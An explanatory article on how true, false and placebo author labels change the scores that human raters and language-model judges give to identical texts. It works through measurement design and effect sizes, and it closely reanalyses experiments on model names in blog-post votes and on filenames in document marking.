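# How Author and Model Labels Change the Scores That People and Language Models Give to AI Outputs

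## How a label's effect on a judge is measured

An attribution label is a statement, true or false, shown to a judge about who or what produced a text. The label effect is the change in a judgment that the label causes while the text stays the same. Suppose a judge gives a chatbot's answer about vaccines 7 out of 10 under the heading "Answer by Model A", and later gives the same answer 8 under the heading "Answer by Model B". The extra point came from the heading or from chance, and repeating the comparison many times will show which.

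The judge may be a person, called a human rater, or a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT), called a model judge. Both score, rank or choose between texts. Developers use model judges to run benchmarks and to supply the rewards that train new models, so a label that shifts scores can affect both a model's rank and its training.

Labels reach judges in several ordinary ways. Leaderboards, which rank AI models, print the models' names. Filenames can also name an author. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave model judges identical documents under different filenames, and one exam answer averaged 3.56 out of 10 under a plain filename and 4.25 under one that credited Claude, Anthropic's model. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often pass work to each other with metadata recording which agent produced it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional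 Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that self-refinement, where a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, can by design mark a text as the judge's own. Disclosure notices are also labels. Popov notes that European Union law has required AI systems since 2026 to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form, and that leading economics journals adopted an AI tool for checking manuscripts in the same year. A journal's AI tool can now easily receive a manuscript marked as AI-generated.

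### What a model judge produces

A model judge receives a prompt with an instruction, a question and one or more responses. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two usual outputs. In scoring, the judge receives one response and returns a number. Popov, for example, asked for a mark from 0 to 10 for writing quality, to one decimal place, with no explanation. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie as a third option.

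Ye and colleagues prefer pairwise comparison for most of their tests because a judge scoring an answer without a reference has little to compare it with, and incidental features of the prompt can easily change the score. In pairwise comparison, however, some judges favour whichever answer is in a particular position. Experimenters therefore swap or randomise the order of the two answers so that they don't mistake an effect of position for an effect of the label.

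Researchers test either output for bias by changing one thing that should not affect the verdict and checking whether it does. One of the changes Ye and colleagues consider is replacing anonymous aliases with well-known model names. They summarise such tests with a robustness rate, the share of cases in which the verdict stays the same after the change. Because a language model can give different verdicts on the same prompt, this rate needs to be compared with their consistency rate, the share of cases in which the verdict stays the same when nothing has changed. If a judge gives the same verdict in 96% of cases when nothing has changed and in 88% after a name appears, the name accounts for roughly 8 points of the instability and ordinary noise for the other 4.

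A robustness rate, however, doesn't measure whether a label helps or hurts. If a name turns ten verdicts in Model A's favour and ten others against it, the rate falls even though Model A has gained nothing on balance. Most questions about labels are about whether a name helps or hurts, and answering them requires average scores or shares of wins under each label.

### Name-swapping before language models

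Social scientists developed this method in studies of people. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned names to nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés and sent them in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names. The study built on similar tests that British researchers had run since at least 1970.

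In survey data on real workers, employers may have seen differences in skill that the researchers could not. Randomly assigning names to the same résumé rules out that explanation, but it doesn't establish what the names conveyed to employers. A name might suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using data on mothers' education and found little relationship with callbacks. Model names are ambiguous in the same way. "Claude" could make a judge think of a company, a reputation for good prose, or simply the fact that a machine wrote the text.

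*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on peer review, which is closer still to the scoring of AI outputs. The experiment used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The share recommending rejection was 22.5% with Smith's name, 48.2% with no name and 65.3% with Inoua's. Reviewers shown Smith's name also rated particular features of the paper higher, such as whether its data supported its conclusions.

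Those three figures come from reviewers whose invitation named no author. In other arms, the invitation named one, and this changed who agreed to review. Of those who replied, 38.5% accepted when they saw Smith's name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's. Reviewers who accepted knowing the paper was Inoua's were also less harsh than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. If every invitation had named an author, the experiment would have understated the penalty for an unknown author, because the name also affected who chose to review.

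### Blind conditions and false labels

In a blind condition, the judge sees no attribution label. Comparing it with a labelled condition shows whether the label raises or lowers scores. In the peer-review experiment, the rejection rates for the two names differed by about 43 percentage points. Compared with the manuscript that carried no name, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 points and Inoua's raised it by about 17. Without the blind condition, a reader could not tell how much of the difference came from favouring a famous author and how much from penalising an obscure one.

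Huber and colleagues used a paper with two authors, so either name was a true label. AI outputs seldom have two authors. If a judge sees Model A's answers under A's name and Model B's answers under B's name, and prefers A's, the reason may be the name, or A may have written better answers. A false label, one that names the wrong author, can separate these explanations. Putting B's name on A's answer changes the label while keeping the text the same.

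### The two-by-two design

The fullest version of this idea takes texts by two authors and shows each text under both names. Chae and colleagues use this design in their labelled experiment, with "self" and "other" in place of two named models. The numbers below are invented. Each is the average score, out of 10, that one judge gave to many texts.

| | Shown as Model A's | Shown as Model B's |
|---|---|---|
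| Model A really wrote it | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Model B really wrote it | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Within each row, the texts stay the same and the label changes. A's texts score 7.6 − 6.8 = 0.8 points higher under A's name than under B's. B's texts also score higher under A's name, by 7.0 − 6.6 = 0.4 points. The label effect is the average of these two differences, 0.6 points.

Within each column, the label stays the same and the real author changes. A's texts score 0.6 points higher than B's when both carry A's name (7.6 − 7.0) and 0.2 points higher when both carry B's name (6.8 − 6.6). The average of these differences, 0.4 points, is the source effect, which is the difference in judgments due to who really wrote the text, whatever the label.

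The interaction is the amount by which the label effect depends on the real author, here 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. (The columns give the same answer, 0.6 − 0.2.) A's name raises the scores of A's texts more than those of B's. The judge may be checking the name against the style and rewarding a match, but the grid gives only the size of the interaction, and other explanations are possible. A single average label effect describes both sets of texts well when the interaction is near zero, but can mislead when it is large.

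An experiment that used only true labels would have produced just two of the four cells, 7.6 for A's texts and 6.6 for B's. The one-point gap is the sum of the label effect (0.6) and the source effect (0.4), so more than half of A's apparent lead is due to its name. With only false labels, B's texts would rank higher, scoring 7.0 under A's name while A's texts score 6.8 under B's name.

Real grids are noisier. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied both the name and the quality of résumés. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American-sounding ones. The gap between names was therefore 2.31 points on weaker résumés and 4.09 on stronger ones, an interaction of 1.78 points. Based on their sample sizes, the standard error of that interaction (the typical size of its chance variation) is roughly 1.6 points. These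 four callback rates alone are therefore not enough to establish the interaction, although the overall gap between the names is well beyond chance. Estimating an interaction precisely takes far more data than estimating either of the two differences it compares.

### Why a placebo label is needed

Besides the name, a labelled prompt has an extra line that a blind prompt lacks, and that line suggests that authorship is relevant to the task. A placebo label, such as "Answer by Model K" when no Model K exists, has the same form and position as a real label but carries no information about the author.

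In the invented example, the texts shown as Model B's averaged 6.7. Suppose the same judge gives these texts an average of 6.8 with no label and 6.5 with the placebo label "Model K". B's name then lowers the score by 0.1 points compared with the blind condition but raises it by 0.2 compared with the placebo. The results differ because this judge takes off 0.3 points for any label, and B's name adds back 0.2. Someone deciding whether to hide names altogether needs the comparison with the blind condition, while someone studying B's reputation needs the comparison with the placebo.

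In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), irrelevant labels shifted most model judges' verdicts under a standard prompt, even though a single model had written both candidates. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) hints at a similar but weaker effect in people, who judged comments with or without a logical fallacy and rated their own confidence. Without source labels, participants were slightly but significantly less confident about the fallacious comments (an average of 3.82 against 3.93). With labels, this difference was no longer significant, which might mean that any label makes people more confident than the reasoning warrants. But the direct test of whether labels changed the difference was not significant either, so the finding is suggestive at most.

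Good placebo labels are hard to make because a judge may take an invented name for an obscure company, and that obscurity can itself lower the score. Popov's closest equivalent to a placebo was adding "_v2" to the end of a filename, which names no one but does suggest that someone revised the text.

### A judge's scores for its own texts

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour text that it, or its model family, actually produced. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a name and much of their training. Self-preference is a source effect, and it can occur without a label if the judge responds to its own style. Any effect of the words "your own answer" is a label effect, which can occur even when the words are false. A study that shows a model its own work under its own name measures both effects together.

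Even in a blind condition, a judge's higher scores for its own texts do not by themselves show bias, because those texts may be better. Suppose Model A gives its own texts 8.0 on average and other models' texts 7.2, while a panel of other judges gives the same two groups 7.4 and 6.6. Both gaps are 0.8 points, most likely because A writes better. A also scores its own texts 0.6 points higher than the panel does, but this reflects leniency, because it scores the other models' texts 0.6 points higher too. Evidence of self-preference would be a positive excess (A's gap minus the panel's), but here the excess is zero.

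Something close to this happened in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, where the model with the largest raw gap in its own favour also received some of the highest scores from nearly every other judge. To correct for this, they adjusted statistically for quality and severity and, before adding labels, paired texts to which a judge had given nearly equal blind scores. No such correction is perfect, because a panel drawn from A's own family, or from models with similar training, may share A's preferences, in which case subtracting the panel's gap would hide a real bias. Where available, human ratings or questions with a known right answer provide an independent check.

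### Units: points, percentage points and Cohen's h

The natural unit for a label's effect on ratings is a point on the scale. Half a point is a larger effect on a scale from 1 to 7 than on one from 0 to 10, so a report of the effect should include the scale. The range of scores that judges actually use also matters. Popov's judges gave 10,944 marks to human-written documents, all between 2.5 and 6.8 out of 10, so a shift of 0.2 points is larger relative to the range they used than to the full scale.

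Label effects on choices and other yes-or-no outcomes are measured in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If a text wins 40% of its comparisons under one name and 50% under another, the label effect is 10 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 25% in wins. Reports that confuse the two measures can make the same result sound modest or dramatic. In the résumé study, for example, the callback gap is 3.2 percentage points, which amounts to 50% more callbacks.

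Percentage points have a drawback when studies start from different levels. A gap between 45% and 65% and a gap between 5% and 25% are both 20 points wide, but the second is easier to detect, because proportions near zero or one vary less from sample to sample. With 46 cases in each group and the usual 5% threshold for significance, a study has about a 48% chance of detecting the gap near the middle and an 82% chance of detecting the one near the bottom. Cohen's h, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by stretching the scale towards its ends. For two proportions p1 and p2 the formula, in the form that Champely, in *Effect size calculation for proportions*, gives for the statistical language R, is

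h = 2 arcsin(√p1) − 2 arcsin(√p2)

with the angles in radians. For 50% and 40%, the first term is 1.571 and the second 1.369, so h is 0.20. The two 20-point gaps come out at 0.40 (45% to 65%) and 0.60 (5% to 25%).

In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) calls an h of 0.20 small, 0.50 medium and 0.80 large. An 80% chance of detecting a small difference at the 5% significance level requires 392 cases in each group. Collecting that many judgments is cheap with a model judge but expensive with human raters.

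Terms like "small" and "large" are rough conventions, and the two older experiments show that they can be a poor guide to practical importance. The gap in rejections between Smith's name and Inoua's gives an h of about 0.89, which counts as large. The gap in callbacks gives an h of about 0.12, which falls short of "small". Yet applicants with African-American-sounding names had to send out about 15 résumés for each callback, compared with about 10 for applicants with White-sounding names.

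## Swapped model names on blog posts: ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as judges

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had language models judge blog posts that were sometimes labelled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a post of about 200 words for each of ten titles, using the same prompt. Each model then judged all 30 posts, including its own, under four conditions: no labels, true labels and two sets of false labels. In one false set, ChatGPT's posts carried Gemini's name, Gemini's carried Claude's, and Claude's carried ChatGPT's. The other set rotated the names the opposite way. Across the three labelled conditions, each model's posts appeared once under every name, which extends the two-by-two design to three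 authors by three labels.

The judges voted for the best post on each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The paper reports the share of votes that each author's posts won. It converts the ratings to percentages, so ten percentage points equal one point on the original scale. According to Saraf and colleagues, labels changed vote shares by up to 50 percentage points and ratings by at most 12.

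### Votes for the best post

With no labels, Claude gave its own posts 46.7% of its votes. With true labels, this rose to 60%, and Gemini's posts received no votes. When Claude's posts carried Gemini's name, Claude gave them only 18.48%. The difference between 60% and 18.48% has a Cohen's h of about 0.88, almost the same as the gap in rejections between Vernon Smith's name and Sabiou Inoua's in the peer-review experiment.

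The results for Gemini as judge are the most complete. The paper reports most of the shares below, and the rest can be calculated by subtraction because the three shares in each condition add up to 100%.

| Real author | No label | Shown as ChatGPT's | Shown as Gemini's | Shown as Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 31.0% | 19.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemini | 12.0% | 20.7% | 11.3% | 51.4% |
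| Claude | 42.7% | 29.3% | 18.7% | 57.7% |

Posts did best under Claude's name and worst under Gemini's, whichever model wrote them. Averaged over the three authors, posts labeled Claude won 57% of the votes, those labeled ChatGPT 27% and those labeled Gemini 16%. The averages by real author, taken over the three names, were much closer: 37% for ChatGPT, 35% for Claude and 28% for Gemini. Without labels, this judge had strongly preferred ChatGPT's and Claude's posts to Gemini's, but with labels its votes mostly followed the names.

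The table also shows that a claim in the paper is wrong. The abstract says Gemini's votes for its own posts collapsed to 11.32% under true labels, and one passage gives the unlabelled share as 45.3%. A later passage gives it as 12.0%. Only the later figure fits, because 45.3% is the share left for ChatGPT's posts after subtracting Gemini's 12.0% and Claude's 42.7%. Gemini's share of votes for its own posts was already low without labels, and it fell by less than one percentage point when Gemini saw the true names.

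ChatGPT gave 50% of its votes to its own posts when the posts had no labels. With true labels, that share fell to 44.66%, while Gemini's share fell to 1.34% and Claude's rose about 11 points to 54%.

### Ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness

The labels shifted the ratings in the same direction as the votes, but by less. Informativeness ratings changed the most, and conciseness ratings barely changed. With true labels, Gemini's posts scored in the low 60s (percent) for informativeness, while Claude's scored between 79% and 88%. Much of that gap may not come from the names, since Gemini's posts averaged only 62% to 78%, depending on the judge, when no names appeared.

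Claude's posts under Gemini's name provide a better test. The three judges rated these posts between 86% and 89% for coherence without labels, and between 77% and 82% under Gemini's name. If the second set of ratings is also for coherence, as the paper's wording suggests, Gemini's name lowered the scores by between 4 and 12 percentage points. This drop is noticeable but far smaller than the 41.5-point difference between Claude's votes for the same posts under the two names.

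### Why vote shares exaggerate

Vote shares have a fixed total, so if one author's posts gain votes, the others must lose them, even if the judge's opinion of those others hasn't changed. *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data* illustrates this general problem with the 24 hours in a day, since more exercise leaves less time for something else. When the total is fixed, a study can identify the effect of one part only relative to the other parts.

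The rotations add to the problem because they change all three labels at once. Suppose authors X, Y and Z write equally good posts on 60 titles, and a judge favors the name X but is unaffected by the names Y and Z. Without labels, each author wins 20 votes. With labels, the posts labeled X win 40 votes, whoever wrote them, and the other two sets split the remaining 20.

| Real author | No labels | True labels | Rotated labels |
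|---|---|---|---|
| X | 33% | 67% | 17% (shown as Y's) |
| Y | 33% | 17% | 17% (shown as Z's) |
| Z | 33% | 17% | 67% (shown as X's) |

X's posts fall by 50 points when they carry Y's name, even though the judge by construction has no bias for or against Y. Losing the name X accounts for 33 of those points, because it returns X's posts to their unlabelled share. The other 17 are lost because Z's posts now carry the favoured name X and take votes from all the others. If the judge had rated each post separately, the name X might have added half a point to whichever posts carried it without changing the other scores.

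The paper concludes that Claude's name raises scores and Gemini's lowers them, but a preference for Claude's name could by itself reduce the votes for text under any other name. Comparing ChatGPT's name with Gemini's is more informative. With Gemini as judge, posts by all three models won about ten points less under Gemini's name than under ChatGPT's, and a rival set of posts carried Claude's name in each case. This gap and the lower ratings for Claude's posts under Gemini's name make a separate dislike of Gemini's name plausible.

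Votes also inflate label effects because they record which post came first but not by how much. If three posts are about equally good, a name that adds a tenth of a point to a post's score can win it every vote. That seems close to the situation here, since the paper reports that the author who read all the posts found them hard to rank.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a similar difference between choices and ratings when they varied irrelevant features of the text itself. They took responses that a model judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. These changes reversed about 35% of the judge's pairwise choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by its separate scores. In another test, with pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave identical scores in 85% to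 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when asked to choose. The judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and the tests didn't change author names, so the percentages don't carry over to Saraf and colleagues' experiment. But a judge that rarely declares a tie needs some basis for deciding close calls, and a familiar name could provide one.

The swings in votes still matter in practice, because a benchmark that ranks models by their share of wins would reproduce them in full. But they don't measure how much higher a judge rates a text because of its label.

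### The judge's own name or Claude's name

Saraf and colleagues write that, in the first rotation, the judges consistently favoured outputs they believed to be their own, but the paper's figures mostly do not support this.

One of the paper's two examples is the 51.35% that Gemini gave to a set of posts in the first rotation. The paper describes these as Claude's posts under Gemini's name, but that rotation had no such posts. The figure belongs to Gemini's posts under Claude's name, as the paper's later discussion confirms. The posts labeled as Gemini's, which ChatGPT had written, received 19.35%. If Gemini believed the labels, it gave the fewest votes to the posts it thought were its own.

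The other example is a 54.15% share of Claude's votes, which the paper describes in two incompatible ways. In one passage, these votes went to Claude's posts labeled as ChatGPT's, in which case Claude was voting for text presented as a rival's. In another, they went to text labeled as Claude's, which would fit equally well with Claude favoring its own name or with all the judges favoring Claude's name.

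The paper reports that ChatGPT gave 53.01% of its votes to Claude's posts when they carried ChatGPT's name. This seems to support the claim better, but ChatGPT gave the same posts 54% under Claude's name, so its own name brought no advantage. The 53.01% may also belong to different posts under a different label. Elsewhere the paper mentions a gain of up to 45 points for "Gemini-labeled content" with ChatGPT as judge. Taken literally, this contradicts the paper's other figures, in which posts falsely labelled as Gemini's lost more than 20 points. If the phrase instead means posts that Gemini wrote, ChatGPT probably gave the 53.01% to those posts under Claude's name, up from about 7% without labels. On that reading, and taking the second description of Claude's 54.15%, all three judges gave more than half their votes to Gemini's posts when these carried Claude's name. This would also explain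 the reported swings of about 50 points, since ChatGPT had given the same posts 1.34% under their true name.

The true-label condition is a simpler test of whether judges favour their own names, because a judge that does should give its own posts more votes once it knows which they are. Only Claude's votes for its own posts rose, by 13.3 points, while ChatGPT's fell by 5.3 points and Gemini's by 0.7. Because the vote total is fixed, these falls don't prove that ChatGPT or Gemini disliked its own name, but they suggest that Claude's name attracted votes more strongly than the judge's own.

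As an explanation, Saraf and colleagues suggest that models may absorb the prestige of certain names from their training data or from later tuning, but they didn't test this. *BiasScope* (2026), a study of automated ways to find biases in model judges, lists such "brand effects" as a known type of bias under the name "compassion fade", a term from the psychology of how people respond to anonymous individuals. It defines this bias as any systematic difference between judgments of the same content under a well-known model name and under an anonymous identifier. Saraf and colleagues used no placebo label, so they can't say how the judges would have treated a name with no reputation.

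Chae and colleagues criticise the experiment on two grounds. Real model names make it unclear whether a shift reflects self-preference or reputation, and each blog post carries its writer's style, which a judge might recognise. The first objection is decisive for Claude as judge, because its own name was also the favoured one. It is weaker for Gemini, which voted against its own name, a result that an experiment with only Claude as judge could not have revealed. The second objection doesn't undermine the basic label effect, because a post's style stays the same when its label changes, but it does make it harder to know whether the judges believed the false labels. A model that recognised its own writing under a rival's name might have discounted the label, and the vote shares would not show it. To avoid both problems, Chae and colleagues had their judges score sets of story elements that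 models had picked from a fixed list, and labelled each set only as the judge's "own selection" or as that of "another language model".

### Ten titles and three judges from 2025

The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't report how many votes each judge cast. A share of 18.48% can't come from ten single votes, so the judges must have voted several times on each title. The shares without labels are all consistent with 150 votes per judge, or 15 per title. Repeated votes average out a judge's inconsistency, but they don't show how the judge would vote on other titles.

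How much this matters depends on how similar the repeated votes were. In the worst case, a judge always votes the same way on a given title, so each share rests on just ten independent observations. Claude's votes for its own posts fell from 60% under its own name to 18.48% under Gemini's. Treating the two conditions as separate samples, that drop of 41.5 points would have a standard error of about 20 points, roughly half its size. The rise from 46.7% to 60% would have a standard error of about 22 points and would be very weak evidence of an effect. In the best case, all 150 votes are independent, the standard error of the rise is only about 6 points, and the rise is fairly convincing. The actual votes lie somewhere between these cases, so the largest swings are probably real, but individual changes of 10 or 15 points are uncertain.

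Standard formulas for error bars would not have fully solved this. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), standard errors that allow for grouped items tend to be too small when there are few groups, and ten titles make only ten groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares several kinds of interval on grouped questions and reports that only those from a Bayesian method that modeled the grouping contained the true value as often as intended at every sample size.

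When the true names appeared, all three judges gave Claude's posts a larger share than before, by about 11 points for ChatGPT, 13 for Claude and 15 for Gemini. This agreement is more reassuring, because three models from different companies are unlikely to shift together like this by chance. But they all read the same 30 short posts, in one genre and written to one prompt, so their agreement can't show that the effect extends to exam answers, computer code or long reports.

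All three judges were models in use in 2025, several generations behind those of late 2026, and the names' reputations may also have changed since then. With 2026 judges, Popov found that changing the name in a filename typically moved a rating by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, compared with a maximum of 1.2 points in Saraf and colleagues' experiment.

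## The same text under different filenames

Popov had model judges mark each document on its own, which avoided the distortions of vote shares, the main measure in the blog-post experiment by Saraf and colleagues. In two preregistered studies, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all from 2026, marked identical documents under different filenames.

Popov started from Refine, an AI tool that economics journals adopted in 2026. In *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, Rousseau (2026) told members of the American Economic Association that its journals would run Refine only on papers at or near the stage of an invited revision, and only to find technical mistakes, not to judge a paper's importance. Popov instead asked general-purpose models to mark writing quality. The results therefore have little bearing on Refine and are more relevant to what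 could happen if editors, teachers or developers let a model grade files without hiding the filenames.

### Four human documents, then 90 model-written ones

Study 1 used four human-written documents and six filenames. One filename was plain, some credited AI models, and others included a person's name, such as Sergey (Popov's own first name). Each judge marked every combination of document and filename 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10, for a total of 10,944 marks.

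In Study 2, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each answered the same 30 briefs, producing 90 texts. Ten briefs asked for academic texts, ten for general essays and ten for reports. Their subjects included the neutrality of money, a parking appeal and a comparison of Welsh bards with troubadours. Each text appeared under eight filenames: a plain one, one ending in "_v2", three naming the AI developers, and three naming people (Sergey, Chen and Catherine). Each judge marked every combination of text and filename 12 times, for a total of 25,920 marks across all judges. The study cost $47.66.

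### Average effects

In Study 1, the average effects of the filenames were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 points, and their direction differed between judges. Popov found no consistent preference for a judge's own name or for a rival's, and no penalty for an Asian name. A person's name did raise marks compared with the plain filename. Calculated from Popov's estimates, the average increase with Sergey's name was 0.12 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.09 for Gemini 4 Argon. But Sonnet's average marks were just as high when the filename credited an AI model, so its increase reflects low marks under the plain filename rather than a preference for human authors.

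The pattern was clearer in Study 2, where all three judges gave the same texts lower marks under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 points (Sol), 0.12 (Sonnet) and 0.13 (Argon). The difference went in this direction for all 30 briefs with Sol and Argon, and for 26 with Sonnet. Models had written every text, so all the human names were false.

Study 1 used only four documents, which is too few to show what a label does on average. Its results therefore can't support the conclusion that judges penalise AI names only when a machine wrote the text.

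### How opposite effects cancel

Sonnet's reaction to its own family's name shows why. On the four human documents, the effect of that name on Sonnet's marks was −0.09, −0.56, −0.49 and +0.75 points. The average is

(−0.09 − 0.56 − 0.49 + 0.75) / 4 ≈ −0.10.

The average understates how much the name mattered, because increases and decreases in the marks partly cancel out. Ignoring their direction, the changes averaged 0.47 points, nearly five times as much. A researcher who tested only the fourth document would have reported that Sonnet strongly favours its own name, and testing only the second would have led to the opposite conclusion.

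The 152 repetitions, like the repeated votes on ten blog titles, don't show how Sonnet would treat another document. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists against the same mistake of counting one model's repeated answers as separate participants. If we treat the four documents as a random sample, the standard error of Sonnet's average is about 0.30 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −1.1 to +0.9. That interval is so wide that we can infer almost nothing from the average about documents in general.

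Repetition is similarly limited as a way to make grades more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 model judges marked 2,377 student essays, and nearly every judge marked each essay at least three times. Averaging the repeated marks made each judge more consistent, but on three of the four English essay sets, each judge's marks were still less accurate than those of a second trained human marker.

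### Persistent and document-specific effects

Popov therefore splits the effect of a label into two parts. The persistent part is the same for every document, and the document-specific part is the remainder. If a name adds 0.2 points to one essay and 0.4 to another, its persistent effect is the average, 0.3, and the document-specific parts are −0.1 and +0.1. Popov then asks how much of the variance due to labels is persistent, after removing the noise from a limited number of repetitions.

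In Study 2, the persistent share of the variance was about 64% for Sol, 18% for Sonnet and 63% for Argon. Variances are squared, so their square roots give a better sense of the size of the effects. For Sol and Argon, the typical document-specific effect was about three quarters as large as the typical persistent one. For Sonnet, it was more than twice as large. Popov concludes that the document-specific bias is often stronger, which fits the results for Sonnet but not for Sol or Argon in this study.

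The same calculation gives similar shares for the human documents in Study 1 (57%, 19% and 62%), but the similarity is partly an artifact of averaging over only four documents. Four chance differences don't cancel completely, so their average still contains a quarter of the document-specific variance. A judge with no persistent bias would therefore have a share of about 25%, which is more than Sonnet's 19%.

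Popov's preregistered calculation avoids this by multiplying a label's effects on different documents, so that on average only the effect common to the documents remains. The estimated persistent shares in Study 1 are 43% for Sol, −8% for Sonnet and 50% for Argon. A real share can't be negative, so the estimate for Sonnet means only that the data show no sign of a persistent effect. The two sets of figures are consistent. For Sol, 43% plus a quarter of the other 57% gives the 57% from the first calculation. With 90 texts, the problem nearly disappears, and the two calculations agree to within about one percentage point.

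The Study 1 shares are still very uncertain. The 95% interval for Sonnet runs from −21% to 84%, compared with 12% to 25% in Study 2. But the human documents do establish that large document-specific effects exist, and Study 2 shows that they aren't limited to human writing.

Benchmark designers could measure a persistent effect once and subtract it from every score, but to correct a document-specific effect they would have to mark each text under several names. An author whose one paper loses half a point is not helped by an equal gain on someone else's paper. Popov doesn't explain why a name helps one document and hurts another, and leaves that question to later research.

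### Why "no label" is not always neutral

Popov concludes that judges prefer people to language models as authors, and that a filename with no informative label often scores lower than either. So an AI name, which lowers scores by 0.11 to 0.13 points in Study 2 compared with a person's name, often raises them slightly compared with a plain filename. An author deciding whether to disclose the use of AI would want to know which of the two the judge would otherwise see.

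The judge reads even a plain filename, and may take it as a sign of a rough draft or of a file that nobody cared to name. We can't tell from Popov's data whether this happens, but the data do show that a researcher can't treat the unlabelled score as the "true" one and count every difference from it as bias.

Labelling the source as unknown can also lower a text's score. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges ranked responses labelled "Unknown" below those labelled as written by a human or a language model.

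Meaningless names can also change a decision, and not always in the same direction. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a forum post from September 2026, describes an experiment in which three openly downloadable models reviewed Python code. For each snippet, the reviewer chose between merging the code at once and testing it first, while the experimenter varied only the line that named the submitter. With English instructions, meaningless names made Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B 7.7 percentage points more likely to merge the code at once than no name did. The same names on the same code lowered that probability by 2.1 points with Polish instructions and by 3.1 points with Chinese instructions.

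OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reacted far more strongly. The label "an external assistant" cut its probability of merging by 20 points, more than the name of any real model did. The experiment used only 63 code items and ran the models without step-by-step reasoning, so the exact figures may not carry over to other reviewers. But reputation can't explain a drop that large, because the label doesn't name a particular model.

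### A judge's own text and its own name

Study 2 also allows a direct comparison between a judge's preference for its own family's writing and its preference for its own family's name. To measure the first, Popov estimates the scores the judge would have given those texts without that preference, using the six pairings in which judge and writer come from different families.

For example, suppose GPT gives Claude's texts an average of 5.0, and Gemini scores GPT's texts 0.4 points higher than Claude's. If judges differ only in how strict they are, GPT should give its own texts 5.4. If it gives them 5.7, the excess is 0.3 points. Popov's method combines this estimate with a second one, which uses Claude as the outside judge and replaces Claude's texts with Gemini's.

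The table gives this excess under the plain filename, then the effect of the judge's own family name on scores for the same texts, compared with the average of the two rival names. 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Judge | Excess for its own family's text, no name shown | Effect of its own family's name on that text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 (0.24 to 0.44) | +0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) |
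| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 (−0.42 to −0.14) | +0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 (0.38 to 0.72) | +0.16 (0.11 to 0.20) |

The text affected Sol's scores about 19 times as much as the name did. Both affected Argon's scores, but the extra points it gave its own family's writing were three and a half times the effect of the name, and it gave them in all 30 briefs. Sonnet gave its own family's texts lower scores, and its own name made no detectable difference. The study could reliably detect only name effects of about 0.08 points or more with Sonnet, so a small preference for its own name remains possible.

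Researchers disagree about what self-preference is, and this kind of excess may reflect a judge's taste as much as bias towards itself. But the filename can't have caused it, because it contained no names. Removing names from the filenames would leave most of the advantage Argon gives Gemini's texts, and nearly all of the advantage Sol gives GPT's.

These estimates can also be wrong, because with only three model families, each prediction depends on just two outside judges. An unusual bias in either one would shift it. For example, if Gemini gave unusually low marks to Claude's style, GPT's predicted mark for its own texts would be too high and its excess too low.

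### How much a tenth of a point matters

The marks in Study 1 covered a range of only 4.3 points on the scale from 0 to 10. An effect of 0.12 points is about 3% of that range, and the 0.75 points that Sonnet's own name added to one document are about 17%.

Other arbitrary choices can change marks more than the filename does. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark the same responses on different numerical scales, then converted the results to a 0–100 range. Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the average by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and raised it by 0.3 on a set of mathematics problems. The larger shift equals about 0.4 points on Popov's scale, more than three times the amount by which an AI name lowered the mark.

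The choice of judge affects scores even more. Sunkavalli found that the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points out of 1,000 on the same Portuguese essays. Changing the model version shifted scores by up to 133 points.

These comparisons somewhat understate how much a filename matters when texts are ranked. A harsh judge lowers the scores of all the texts it grades, so much of its severity doesn't affect their ranking. A filename affects only the text that carries it. If ten essays have their authors' names in the filenames and an eleventh has "Claude", the eleventh loses the full 0.12 points relative to the others.

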